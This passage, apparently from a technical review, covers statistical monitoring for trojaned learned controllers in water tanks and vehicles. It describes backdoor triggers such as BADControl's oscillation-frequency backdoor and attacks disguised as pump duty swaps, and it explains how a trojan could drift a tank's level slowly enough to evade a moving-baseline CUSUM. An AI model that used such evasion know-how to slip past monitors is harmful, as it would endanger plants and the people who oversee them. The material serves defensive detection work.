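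Zero false positives in a week is a good result, but if false alarms occur independently, a true rate of one every 2.3 days would still produce a clean week 5% of the time. SCADMAN also checks each cycle separately and uses the current state as the starting point for the next, so small deviations within the tolerance never add up to an alarm. Adepu and colleagues suggest simulating several cycles at once to detect slow attacks. In another 2016 paper, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues study how far physics-based detection can limit such stealthy attackers.

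A larger obstacle for trojan detection is that SCADMAN trusts the original control code. It detects when a PLC departs from its approved program, whether through new firmware, altered memory or a changed limit. In a trojaned network, the approved program itself contains the trojan, so an identical copy inside SCADMAN would compute the same harmful command. SCADMAN would need to replace the copy with a trusted reference policy. The error margins would still be useful, since they accept any command the reference could have issued given the sensor noise, but they would not cover the reference's own errors.

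The testbed design also relies on several PLCs measuring the physical effects of one another's actions. If one PLC secretly opens a valve, another measures the extra inflow. If a single compromised controller handles every sensor and valve in a plant, it can report readings that are false but consistent with one another.

### Watching performance

A monitor does not need a clean controller if it measures how well the plant performs. For the tank, the natural measure is the tracking error, the gap between the actual level and the 3-metre target. Suppose this error has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres in clean running and grows by one standard deviation per step after the trojan opens the valve. A CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation then adds 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, for a total of $k^2/2$ after $k$ steps, and reaches 12.5 after five steps. The level is then 25 centimetres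 too high, and 15 steps remain before the tank overflows.

This estimate is optimistic because tracking errors persist from one reading to the next, so the threshold would have to be higher. Testing the tracking error also detects a trojan later than closed-loop prediction does, because the damage must first start to build up. It would miss a trojan that wore out the valve while holding the level at exactly 3 metres. If the plant computes its reward during operation, testing for a deteriorating reward covers more of what the designers cared about.

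Urbina and colleagues' survey includes a related safety check, which projects the plant's state forwards and raises an alarm if the state will cross a limit. For the tank, a 20-step projection would raise the alarm on the trojan's first command. It would not raise the alarm when a clean controller opens the valve fully to refill the tank from 2.5 metres, because overflow would still be 30 steps away.

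### DEXTER

A statistic chosen by hand may miss a change that nobody anticipated. DEXTER, introduced by Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, instead learns what normal time series look like. It takes the last ten observations and computes a large set of features for each variable, such as the median, the number of peaks, the correlation between successive values and the frequency spectrum. An isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that repeatedly split the clean data at random values, then scores these features. An unusual point is separated from the rest after a few splits, so a short path through the trees means a high anomaly score.

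DEXTER+C, the version with CUSUM, accumulates the score minus its clean average. Its threshold is set on held-out clean episodes, with a target of false alarms in 1% of them. The published procedure lets the running sum go below zero when computing the threshold but resets it at zero in operation, so the sum reaches high values more often in operation. A random-walk approximation puts the real false alarm rate at about 2% for long episodes. The drift allowance is exactly the clean average, the same choice that made the tank's threshold so large. This choice works for episodes of about 200 steps, but over a month of clean running the sum would cross any threshold set from such short episodes.

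Nasvytis and colleagues built new benchmarks in which random noise is present from the start and only its correlation over time changes. In one benchmark the agent observes only the noise, and in the others the noise disturbs either the observations or the true state of a simulated task. They compared DEXTER with PEDM, which is in effect a learned version of the standard physics-based detector. PEDM uses neural networks trained to predict the next state from the current state and action, and it scores the prediction error. The table gives average detection times in steps for some of the tests, with CUSUM applied to both detectors. Values of about 200 mean the detector almost never raised an alarm before the episode ended.

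| Change in the simulated task | PEDM with CUSUM | DEXTER+C |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-only series becomes correlated | 200.0 | 19.8 |
| Cart-pole, medium sensor noise becomes correlated | 133.0 | 13.1 |
| Cart-pole, medium state noise becomes correlated | 53.1 | 17.8 |
| Robot arm, light sensor noise becomes correlated | 21.3 | 60.9 |
| Cart-pole, minor offset in the actions | 200.0 | 44.0 |
| Cart-pole, severe offset in the actions | 1.1 | 52.8 |

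DEXTER had the highest AUC in 30 of the 32 tests with correlated noise. On older benchmarks with abrupt changes, it did better than PEDM on minor changes but worse on most severe ones. DEXTER+C did not detect larger changes faster. On the cart-pole task (balancing a pole on a moving cart), it needed 42 to 48 steps for minor changes, 50 to 70 for most severe ones, and 200 when the severe change was an extra force. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to the window that the features require, and suggest combining DEXTER with PEDM.

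All the tests were simulations without trojans. In principle DEXTER could detect commands that the plant carries out as given, because it scores the shape of the whole trajectory, not just whether each step obeys physics. A tank that fills steadily looks different from one that stays near 3 metres. But ten readings at the tank take 100 seconds, half the time it takes to overflow, and an ordinary change in demand also alters the features.

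### A controller that never switches

All the remedies so far rely on the controller behaving differently once the trojan activates. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2026) studies a backdoor that leaves the control law unchanged before, during and after the attack. It targets two standard linear controllers rather than neural networks: PID and the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which multiplies the measured errors by fixed gains that minimise a cost function. Engineers often tune such controllers on recorded data, and an attacker who corrupts the data can make the closed loop over-amplify disturbances at a frequency the attacker chooses. The trigger is a disturbance that oscillates at that frequency.

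The experiments involved cars and small robots, not plants. In simulated adaptive cruise control, the attacker drove in front of an honest car and repeatedly sped up and slowed down. The honest car copied the movement, and the victim behind it over-reacted and crashed into the honest car. In lane keeping, patches on the road made the victim's lane measurements oscillate. The table includes the peak gain, converted from decibels. Peak gain is the largest factor by which the closed loop amplifies a disturbance at any frequency.

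| Result with the backdoor | PID | LQR |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, attacker accelerating at up to 3 m/s² | 33% | 78% |
| Crashes, attacker accelerating at 3.5 to 5 m/s² | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the car's width that entered the other lane | 62% | 43% |
| Peak gain, cruise control | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| Peak gain, lane keeping | 2.5 | 1.9 |

With clean controllers, the same manoeuvres caused no crashes or lane intrusion. On small robots driving at 1 metre a second, the attack caused a crash in half the trials when the attacker varied its speed by up to 0.25 metres a second, and in all trials with larger variations.

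Burbano and colleagues also ran an automated search for dangerous manoeuvres for more than 15 hours per controller. It found only one crash in 30 runs with the PID controller and none in 30 runs with the LQR controller, because it always tried to close the gap between the cars immediately, whereas the attack first widens it. A frequency analysis is a more direct check for a linear controller. An owner with a trusted model of the plant can compute the gain at every frequency before deployment and look for a peak.

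Their own defences act during tuning. Penalising large controller parameters reduced the peak gain in three of the four cases but left the LQR cruise controller's peak gain at 5.2. A second method for LQR guarantees an upper limit on the gain as long as data corruption stays within an assumed size. They leave run-time anomaly detection to future work.

At run time, the standard residual would stay normal, since the vehicle obeys its commands. The average tracking error is not much use either, because an oscillation spends as much time above the target as below it. A better statistic measures how much of the tracking error lies at a given frequency $\omega$. If $x_k$ is the error in units of its clean standard deviation, the GLR test for an oscillation of unknown size and timing within the last $N$ readings uses

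$$G_t(\omega) = \frac{1}{N}\left|\sum_{k=t-N+1}^{t} x_k\,e^{-i\omega k}\right|^2$$

For independent Gaussian errors and a window of whole cycles, this statistic exceeds $h$ with probability $e^{-h}$. An oscillation of amplitude $a$ standard deviations raises the statistic's average by $Na^2/4$. With a threshold of 14.8 and one reading a second, an amplitude of 1 takes about 55 seconds to detect and an amplitude of 2 takes about 14, so a growing oscillation becomes much easier to detect with each cycle. As with parallel CUSUMs, checking $m$ frequencies at once raises the threshold by at most $\ln m$.

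Even a detection time of 14 seconds would have been too long in one of the simulated crashes. The attacker's speed changes had a period of 11.4 seconds, and after 12 seconds the victim was too close to stop. The frequency test is useful only where damage takes several cycles to develop.

A plant with a clean controller also responds to an oscillating disturbance, so the monitor should compare the size of the response with the size of the disturbance. Suppose a large customer's draw from the tank rises and falls by 10 litres a second every ten minutes. If the valve didn't move, the level would swing by 9.5 centimetres either side of its average. A larger swing means the controller is amplifying the disturbance, and the monitor needs only the demand meter and the water balance to establish this. Clean feedback loops also amplify some frequencies slightly, so the alarm limit should be above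 the largest gain the design allows.

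## Keeping false alarms rare under normal load variation

The threshold of 14.8 is based on the assumption that the residuals of a clean plant fluctuate randomly around zero. Real residuals also vary with the load (ordinary changes in demand, feed, weather or operating mode) and can stay away from zero for hours. A threshold set to give one false alarm in 30 days may then give several a day.

### Ordinary events that resemble an activation

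Water utilities often rotate their pumps to even out wear. Suppose the tank's first pump delivers 100 litres a second through the fully open valve, and the second delivers 90. After a switch to the second pump, a clean controller has to hold the valve at 56% instead of 50% to meet daytime demand. A monitor that doesn't receive the pump's status records a lasting shift of 6 points, slightly more than the 5-point trojan shift in the valve example. Other routine events have similar effects.

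| Event at the tank | What changes in the data | What would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand peak | The valve opens far beyond its daily average | The demand meter |
| Start-up after cleaning | The valve stays fully open for several minutes | The operators' record of the operating mode |
| Duty-pump change | The same demand needs a different valve opening | The pump's status signal |
| Drift in the level sensor | The controller corrects an error that does not exist | A second level sensor |
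| Controller update | Commands shift slightly but permanently in many states | The date of the update |

*HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well software can tell attacks from other events in a water network. The study simulated C-Town, a standard model network with 7 tanks and 11 pumps, and sorted events into cyberattacks, physical faults, normal transients and sensor faults. One family of events consisted of look-alikes. A pump trip is a real fault that resembles a forged stop signal, and a "masked duty swap" is an attack that resembles an operator rotating the pumps.

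Mu and colleagues compared a hand-written rule tree, a classifier trained on 200 labelled events, and Jev, a commercial model that needs no training on the plant and picks from a fixed list of causes in about a second. Each method received six hours of hourly data, summarised as ten consistency checks and the largest differences between the measurements and a simulation of the network. The first three score columns give the macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the four classes. Guessing would score about 0.25.

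| Method | Familiar event types | Event type missing from the training labels | New event families | Share of attacks recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 87% |
| Rule tree | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 32% |
| Jev | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 34% |

The trained classifier recognises most attacks, but a plant owner has no labelled trojan activations to train it on. When Mu and colleagues left a familiar event type out of the training labels, the classifier did no better than chance on that type. It lost less accuracy on the new families, presumably because many of the new events resembled training events, but it classified every case of pump wear as an attack.

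They also tried a cascade in which a slower language model reviews every event unless Jev and the rule tree agree that it is harmless. The slower model skipped 35–38% of the events with no loss of overall accuracy. But of the 76 look-alike events that the cascade dismissed as harmless, 21 were attacks, including 12 masked duty swaps. An attacker who times a trojan's activation for a pump change would benefit from the same weakness.

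The benchmark counts a command as suspicious if it contradicts the known control logic. C-Town's logic consists of simple level and timer rules, but a learned controller's logic is the network itself, so this check would again need a reference policy. All the events were simulated, and each six-hour window ended two to six hours after the event began. That is soon enough to find the cause of an alarm, but too late to prevent a tank overflow that takes 200 seconds.

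### Conditioning the baseline

Most of these false alarms disappear if the monitor compares each residual with what is normal under the current conditions. Let $c_t$ describe those conditions at step $t$, for instance the demand, the air temperature and the pump on duty. From clean records the engineer estimates the average residual $m(c)$ and its standard deviation $s(c)$ under each set of conditions, and the monitor then scores

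$$\tilde e_t = \frac{e_t - m(c_t)}{s(c_t)}$$

Subtracting $m(c)$ removes the reference's lasting errors wherever the record covers them. If the reference is always 3 points too low at a certain demand, $m(c)$ is 3 there, and subtracting it prevents the false alarm that would otherwise follow in 24 seconds. Dividing by $s(c)$ makes the test less sensitive during the turbulent morning peak and more sensitive at night.

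The conditions must come from signals that the controller cannot influence. If the engineer included the inflow, the model would associate a high inflow with an open valve, and a trojan that opened the valve would look normal. A mode signal set by the learned controller has the same problem, because a trojan could set the mode to start-up before filling the tank.

Similar units can also supply a baseline. Mathieu, Lefèvre and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* to monitor 278 observatories that count sunspots. Because the true number rises and falls over an eleven-year cycle, they divided each station's count by a median across the network, estimated a time-varying mean and variance from the most stable stations, and ran a CUSUM on the residuals. The method found small, lasting errors that earlier analyses had missed. A company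 with ten similar tanks could compare each valve with the median of the others, which removes the effect of a shared heatwave. However, if all ten tanks run the same trojaned policy, a trigger that reaches most of them will also move the median.

A month of readings can miss some normal operating conditions. Ten bands of demand, five of temperature and six operating modes make 300 combinations. A month at the tank gives 259,200 readings, an average of 864 per combination, but most of the readings fall in the common combinations. A January record contains no hot afternoons, and a start-up that happens twice a year may not appear at all.

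In such conditions the monitor has no valid baseline, and each way of dealing with this has a cost:

- Extrapolating from nearby conditions keeps the test running, but an error in $m(c)$ acts like a real shift and can cause a false alarm or cancel a trojan's effect.
- Widening $s(c)$ to allow for the uncertainty reduces false alarms, but doubling it quadruples the detection delay.
- Pausing the test avoids false alarms but leaves a gap. In Rathbun and colleagues' attack, the trigger lies outside the states that the plant normally visits, so the test would pause exactly when the trojan activates.
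- Switching to the fallback controller closes the gap, at the price of running the plant less efficiently until conditions return to the recorded range.

If unfamiliar conditions make up 1% of operating time, the last option gives up roughly 1% of the learned controller's savings. That loss is acceptable for a plant where a wrong command does damage within minutes.

### When each residual resembles the last

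Conditioning removes the part of the residual that the recorded conditions explain. What remains is usually still correlated from one reading to the next, because unmeasured disturbances take time to pass. A common model is the first-order autoregressive process, in which each residual is a fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise:

$$e_t = 0.9\,e_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

Readings $k$ steps apart then have a correlation of $0.9^k$. Positive errors tend to follow positive errors, so their sum varies much more than a sum of independent readings would. For a long run of $n$ readings, each with variance 1, the variance of the sum divided by $n$ approaches the long-run variance,

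$$1 + 2\,(0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = \frac{1+0.9}{1-0.9} = 19$$

For independent readings it is 1. The effect on false alarms follows from treating the CUSUM as a random walk with a downward drift, known as the diffusion approximation. If the sum falls by $m$ per reading on average and has a long-run variance $v$ per reading, an excursion from zero reaches the threshold $h$ with a probability of about

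$$e^{-2mh/v}$$

A CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation has $m = 0.5$. With independent readings, $v = 1$, which gives the usual $e^{-h}$. With an autocorrelation coefficient of 0.9, $v = 19$ and the exponent shrinks from 14.8 to 0.78. The operators would then get a false alarm every few minutes instead of one in 30 days, although the approximation is crude at such short intervals.

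The same problem affects calibration. The 864 readings in an average combination of conditions give about as much information about the mean residual as 45 independent readings would.

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold. Multiplying $h$ by 19, to 281, restores the exponent, but at one reading a second it also increases the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 30 seconds to more than nine minutes. Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart*, automate this kind of correction by estimating the sum of the covariances at all lags from training data.

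**Whitening** means subtracting the predictable part of each residual and testing $e_t - 0.9\,e_{t-1}$, which is independent noise if the model is right. The threshold of 14.8 is valid again, but whitening also removes most of a lasting shift. A shift of 1 appears in full in the first whitened reading and as only 0.1 in all later ones. The whitened noise has a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so the information rate is

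$$I = \frac{0.1^2}{2 \times 0.19} \approx 0.026$$

which is one nineteenth of the independent rate. The delay is again over nine minutes.

Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, conclude that correlation is irrelevant when only the mean changes, which seems to be the opposite conclusion. In their model, the change adds a constant amount at every step, and with a coefficient of 0.9 these amounts accumulate to ten times the size of a single one. A fixed offset that a trojan adds to the valve opening does not accumulate in this way. They also show that if the correlation itself changes, some new value is hardest to detect, and an attacker could design a trojan to produce it.

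Whitening does help with large shifts, because the first whitened reading after the shift contains the whole jump. With a fixed limit of 4.94 standard deviations on the whitened readings, a sudden shift of 2.2 standard deviations in the original residual has about an even chance of causing an alarm at once. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* likewise reports that charts built on a fitted time-series model are preferable in most cases once the shift exceeds 2 standard deviations. But whitening depends on an accurate coefficient. If the true value is 0.95 and the engineer uses 0.9, the whitened readings still have a long-run variance 3.9 times their ordinary variance, and the exponent falls to about a quarter of its intended value.

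**Slower sampling** uses only readings that are far enough apart to be nearly independent. Readings 44 seconds apart have a correlation of 0.01. A month contains fewer of these readings, so the threshold drops to 11.0, but the test needs 22 of them, which takes 16 minutes. Averaging the readings within each interval loses less information than keeping only one.

**The block bootstrap** sets the threshold from data. The engineer cuts the clean record into blocks much longer than the correlation lasts, joins randomly chosen blocks into long artificial records, runs the CUSUM on them, and raises the threshold until false alarms are as rare as required. It needs neither a Gaussian distribution nor a model of the correlation. Mathieu and colleagues calibrated their sunspot monitor this way. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) reports simulations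 with independent but skewed data. When the data were skewed to the right, a conventional CUSUM went far too long between false alarms, while bootstrap thresholds kept the interval within one standard error of the intended 200 readings.

The bootstrap also accounts for the constant that multiplies the exponential in the mean time between false alarms. In the diffusion approximation this constant is about 38, which would allow a threshold of 211 instead of 281. The same refinement could be used with whitening. However, the bootstrap can only rearrange what the record contains, so resampling two quiet weeks cannot reproduce how the residual behaves in a storm.

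| Remedy | Delay for a shift of one standard deviation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 9 minutes | Needs a good estimate of the long-run variance |
| Whitening | 9 minutes, though shifts above about 2 standard deviations may show at once | Needs the right model of the correlation |
| Slower sampling | 16 minutes | Discards readings |
| Block bootstrap | 7 minutes | Needs a long, varied clean record |

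None of the remedies restores the 30-second detection delay, because the correlated readings contain less evidence than independent ones would. A better reference or better conditioning can restore it by removing the slow errors.

### Greenberg and Mannor's test for deteriorating rewards

A fuller description of the correlations can make a test much more sensitive. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, monitor the rewards of a trained policy for a decline. The test needs no model of the policy or the plant. It treats each episode of $T$ steps as a single observation with $T$ components. Episodes are independent, but the rewards within an episode can have any pattern of means, variances and correlations. The engineer estimates the means $\mu_0$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$ from recorded episodes.

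Suppose that after a change every reward falls by the same unknown amount. If the rewards are Gaussian, the most powerful test for a given false alarm rate uses the weighted sum

$$s = \mathbf{1}^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1} X$$

and raises an alarm when it falls below a limit. Here $X$ contains the recent rewards, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, built from copies of $\Sigma_0$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The weights don't depend on how large the fall is. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives little weight to noisy steps and avoids counting the same disturbance twice.

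Greenberg and Mannor also show how much the weighting gains over a plain average as the number of episodes grows. The ratio of the shift to the noise improves by a factor $G$, where

$$G^2 = \frac{a\,b}{T^2}$$

Here $a$ is the sum of all the entries of $\Sigma_0$, and $b$ is the sum of all the entries of its inverse.

If an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations 1 and 10, then $a = 101$, $b = 1.01$ and $G^2 = 101 \times 1.01 / 4 \approx 25.5$. The second reward's noise masks the first reward's signal in the plain average, so the average needs about 25 times as many episodes to detect the same fall.

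A second version of the test allows for changes that affect only some steps. It subtracts the means, multiplies by $\Sigma^{-1}$ and sums only the lowest values (the lowest 90% in the experiments). A mixed version runs this test in parallel with simpler ones.

To control false alarms, Greenberg and Mannor resample whole episodes, which preserves the correlations within each:

1. Draw recorded episodes at random and join them into a long artificial run.
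2. Apply every test at every point where it would run in operation, and note the smallest p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme in clean running.
3. Repeat many times.
4. Set the alarm limit so that only 5% of the artificial runs contain a smaller p-value.

They trained policies in simulation to hold a pendulum upright, make a two-dimensional cheetah run, and make a humanoid figure walk. The last column gives the 5% limit as an average interval.

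| Task | Steps per episode | Reference episodes | Length of a test run | Steps between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | 3,000 | 30 episodes | about 117,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 episodes | about 975,000 |
| Humanoid | 200 | 5,000 | 30 episodes | about 117,000 |

In each scenario, the policy ran normally for a while before the task changed, for example through a larger penalty on control effort, noise added to the actions, or altered gravity, mass or length. Each scenario was repeated 100 times. False alarm rates on fresh clean data were close to the intended 5%.

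The new tests detected every increase in control cost and all the added noise in the pendulum task, usually within a few episodes. The plain average, CUSUM and Hotelling's test, a standard test for a shift in several variables, missed most of these changes. The plain average failed to detect the pendulum's decline even when the control cost tripled. Greenberg and Mannor report that the new tests were orders of magnitude faster in some scenarios. The comparison with CUSUM was fair, since they scaled each reward by its own standard deviation and set the threshold with the same bootstrap. But CUSUM's drift allowance of half a standard deviation made it insensitive to small declines, and it ignored the correlations.

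The older tests sometimes did worse with more data. In HalfCheetah, where later rewards are noisier, they detected some changes better from the first 100 steps than from ten full episodes.

The weighting can also mislead. In the pendulum task, the variance differs between steps by up to five orders of magnitude, so a few steps dominate the sum. When Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pole, most rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the weighted tests failed. Only the mixed test gave reasonable results in every scenario.

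None of the scenarios involved a trojan. A few episodes of HalfCheetah last several thousand steps, so this test is better suited to slow harm than to fast harm such as an overflowing tank. A continuous plant also has no natural episodes. Each day could count as one if the days were alike, but recording even the 300 reference episodes that sufficed for HalfCheetah would take most of a year and mix summer with winter. The test fits a batch process much better because the process repeats the same recipe.

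### Separating a change in load from a change in behaviour

A summer heatwave changes how often the plant visits each state, which statisticians call covariate shift. A trojan changes what the controller does in a given state. This is concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. A monitor for trojans should react to concept shift but tolerate covariate shift.

Conformal test martingales detect change without assuming a distribution. Suppose the monitor has 999 recorded residuals from clean operation and only four are larger than the new one. The new residual then has a conformal p-value of about 5 in 1,000. While nothing changes, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by a factor above 1 for small p-values and below 1 for large ones, and raises an alarm when the score reaches $c$. Without a change,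 the score behaves like the capital in the fair game behind the CUSUM bound, so the chance that it ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$.

The basic version reacts to any change in the data, including a harmless one. Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, constructed martingales that respond to concept shift alone. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, instead reweight the recorded data to match the current load. If high demand made up 10% of the record and now makes up 40% of readings, each recorded high-demand residual counts four times and each of the others two-thirds. A second martingale looks only at the inputs. When it detects a shift, the reweighting starts, and the two together suggest a cause:

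| Inputs-only martingale | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Harmless change in load |
| Alarm | Alarm | Inputs too far outside the record |
| No alarm | Alarm | Changed relation between inputs and outputs |

Prinster and colleagues tested the weighted martingale on prediction models, not controllers. On medical-expenditure data with a harmless shift after the 500th observation, the standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms and the weighted one did not. On images with increasing brightness distortion, the weighted martingale raised no alarm at mild and moderate levels but did at the most severe level.

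For harmful concept shifts, they set the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. The average detection delays on three datasets were 116, 190 and 173 observations, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for a method that tracks the model's errors directly. When they combined the martingale with the Shiryaev–Roberts test and allowed one false alarm per 20,000 observations, the delays fell to 102, 156 and 143. With one observation from the tank every ten seconds, the shortest of these delays is 17 minutes, and a false alarm would still come about every 2.3 days.

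The method has two further problems in a plant. The guarantee for the weighted version assumes that observations are independent once the load is taken into account, so the residuals need whitening first. The method can also misdiagnose a trojan with a physical trigger, because the inputs and the behaviour change together. If the trigger is a large customer drawing water in a rhythm never seen before, both martingales may raise an alarm, and the method would attribute it to unusual inputs. Operators should therefore not dismiss such an alarm as only a change in load.

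A martingale also can't detect a change that was there from the start. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) gives an example in which a harmful shift is present from the first observation, and the capital never grows because the data don't change. Even when the shift came a little later and cut accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, the martingale detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs. A trojan that is already active when the monitor starts would go undetected for the same reason.

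### Baselines that move

A fixed baseline such as BehaviorGuard's eventually becomes wrong as the plant ages, its customers change and the seasons pass. The common solution is a moving average of recent data, but this adapts to gradual changes caused by a trojan as readily as to seasonal ones.

Suppose the monitor compares the tank's level with its average over roughly the past week, weighted towards recent readings. If the level drifts steadily, the average lags it by seven days' drift. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 5 centimetres tends to fall back to zero as long as the lag is below 2.5 centimetres. A trojan can therefore raise the target level by up to 2.5 centimetres a week without causing a clear signal. After 36 weeks at that rate, the level is 3.9 metres, leaving 10 centimetres of headroom instead of a metre.

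Averaging over 30 days would slow the trojan to shifting the level by 2.5 centimetres a month. But if the normal level rises by 10 centimetres over three months as operators prepare for summer, the 30-day average lags by 3.3 centimetres and the CUSUM raises a false alarm. The weekly average lags by only 0.8 centimetres and does not cause a false alarm.

The sunspot monitor makes the same trade-off openly. Mathieu and colleagues subtract each station's average over eleven years and do not monitor changes slower than that. For an observatory this is harmless, whereas a plant has physical limits that don't move with the seasons. Several measures reduce the risk:

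- Let the baseline depend on measured demand and temperature instead of on time, so that it has less reason to move.
- Keep the original baseline and run a second, slower test on how far the moving one has strayed from it.
- Stop updating while the CUSUM is well above zero, so that a suspected activation doesn't become part of the baseline.
- Have an engineer approve any movement beyond a fixed total.

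Prinster and colleagues take a related precaution by freezing the recorded residuals once adaptation begins, although the weights continue to change.

A controller update immediately makes the old baseline wrong. Before the new version takes over, the owner can run it on recorded measurements, compare its commands with those of the old version, and set the new baseline from the differences. The owner should also review these differences, because an update is another opportunity to introduce a trojan. Resetting the baseline automatically after every update would make the test treat whatever the new version does as normal.

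### How many alarms operators can handle

Standards for alarm systems are a starting point for deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists their targets for large process plants with a central control room. An operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes on average, and no more than ten in any ten-minute period. About 5% of alarms should have high priority. Under the same standards, the most an operator can manage in the long run is 12 alarms an hour, according to Chemical Engineering.

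One alarm every ten minutes adds up to 4,320 in 30 days, of which 216 may be high priority. A trojan monitor with one false alarm a month uses less than 0.5% of that high-priority budget. If a site has 100 learned controllers, each with its own monitor, their false alarms use almost half of the budget.

The ten-minute target gives an operator time to assess the situation, act and see the plant recover. But the tank overflows in 200 seconds, so an alarm there has to switch to the fallback controller automatically. A false alarm then causes an unnecessary handover, and the allowable false alarm rate depends on how many of those the plant can tolerate.

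Keeping operators' trust requires a lower false alarm rate than keeping their workload manageable. A monitor that raises one false alarm a month raises 120 in ten years. If there is one real activation in that time, at most 1 alarm in 121 is real, or 1 in 241 if the monitor misses half of all activations. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators who receive many poor alarms habitually ignore them, and after 120 false alarms in a row operators would learn to ignore this one.

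An alarm has an even chance of being real only if false alarms are as rare as activations, at one in ten years. With independent readings, achieving this rate raises the CUSUM threshold by $\ln 120 \approx 4.8$ and adds only ten seconds to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. With an autoregressive coefficient of 0.9, it adds three minutes. A year of records is too short to confirm such a low rate, so the estimate depends entirely on the model of clean behaviour.

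Requiring two different monitors to agree can also reduce false alarms. If each has one false alarm a month and their errors are independent, both will raise one within five minutes of each other about once in 360 years. But load changes tend to affect both monitors at once. A change of duty pump, for example, moves the valve opening and the flow into the tank in the same minute, so two monitors that both lack the pump's status would raise false alarms together.

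## Tests for short activations and fixed deadlines

CUSUM keeps the average detection delay short, which is the wrong aim when an alarm is useless after a deadline. Suppose a plant suffers damage unless the alarm comes within ten readings of the trojan's activation. A test that always raises the alarm on the twelfth reading has an average delay of 12 readings but never prevents the damage. A test that raises it on the eighth reading nine times out of ten, and on the hundredth otherwise, has a longer average delay of about 17 readings but prevents the damage 90% of the time.

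A short activation creates a similar deadline. If a sequence-based trigger sets off eight harmful commands and the last one completes the damage, only an alarm within eight readings can prevent it. A later alarm is still useful because it warns the owner before the attacker uses the trigger again. Average delay therefore remains a reasonable measure for activations that do no lasting harm on their own. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky, 2022) makes the same distinction between air pollution, which is worth detecting even after it has ended, and an attack that has already hit its target.

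### Counting late alarms as misses

Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov (2012), in *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes*, count every alarm after the deadline as a miss. If the deadline is $m$ readings, the best test solves

$$\text{minimise}\ \ \sup_{\nu}\ \mathbb{P}_{\nu}(T \ge \nu + m \mid T \ge \nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{k}\ \mathbb{P}_{\infty}(k \le T < k + n) \le \alpha$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_\nu$ is the probability when the trojan activates at step $\nu$, and $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ is the probability when it never activates. The first expression is the highest chance of a miss over all activation steps. The second limits the chance of a false alarm in any period of $n$ readings to $\alpha$. An alarm on the first reading after activation counts the same as one on the last reading before the deadline.

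Sokolov and colleagues recommend a stricter limit, $\alpha$, on the chance of a false alarm in the next $n$ readings given that none has occurred so far. This limit guarantees a mean time between false alarms of at least $1 + n(1/\alpha - 1)$ readings. In practice the limit and the mean time are usually interchangeable, because the times between false alarms roughly follow a geometric distribution.

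### Two tests with a limited memory

The appropriate test depends on what the designer knows about how long the activation lasts. Sokolov and colleagues derive three tests by looking for the start and end of the activation that best explain the log-likelihood ratios $z_1, \dots, z_t$.

If the duration is completely unknown, the monitor has to consider every possible start and end. It has already tested the earlier ends at earlier steps, so at each new step it only has to test activations that continue up to the present, which is what ordinary CUSUM does.

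If the activation lasts at most $m$ readings, the monitor can ignore starts further back than that. This gives the **window-limited CUSUM**, which raises an alarm when

$$\max_{t-m+1 \le k \le t}\ \sum_{i=k}^{t} z_i \ \ge\ h$$

If the activation lasts exactly $m$ readings, only one start is compatible with an end at step $t$. The maximum disappears and leaves the **finite moving average**:

$$\sum_{i=t-m+1}^{t} z_i \ \ge\ h$$

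Unlike CUSUM, both tests have to store the last $m$ scores. However, the finite moving average needs less information about the size of the change. For a Gaussian shift of $\delta$, the sum of the scores is $\delta$ times the sum of the readings, minus a constant. The monitor can therefore compare the sum of the last $m$ readings with a limit, and the designer only has to choose the direction of the shift.

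When a single command does all the damage, $m$ is 1, so there are no successive readings to add up. Both tests become a fixed limit on each reading, which George Moustakides proved optimal for this case in 2014. To catch a trojan's first command to open the breaker, the monitor would have to raise an alarm at every opening. A clean controller opens the breaker with probability 0.001 at each step, so at one sample a second the monitor would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

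### Why the shorter sums drop out

The window-limited CUSUM applies the same threshold to every sum, whether it contains one score or $m$. In *Sequential detection of transient changes in stochastic-dynamical systems* (2015), Do, Fillatre and Nikiforov gave each length of sum its own threshold, $h_1, \dots, h_m$, and looked for the best combination.

At the deadline, the monitor has exactly $m$ readings from after the activation. If their scores add up to at least $h_m$, the alarm comes in time, whatever happened earlier. For Gaussian readings this gives

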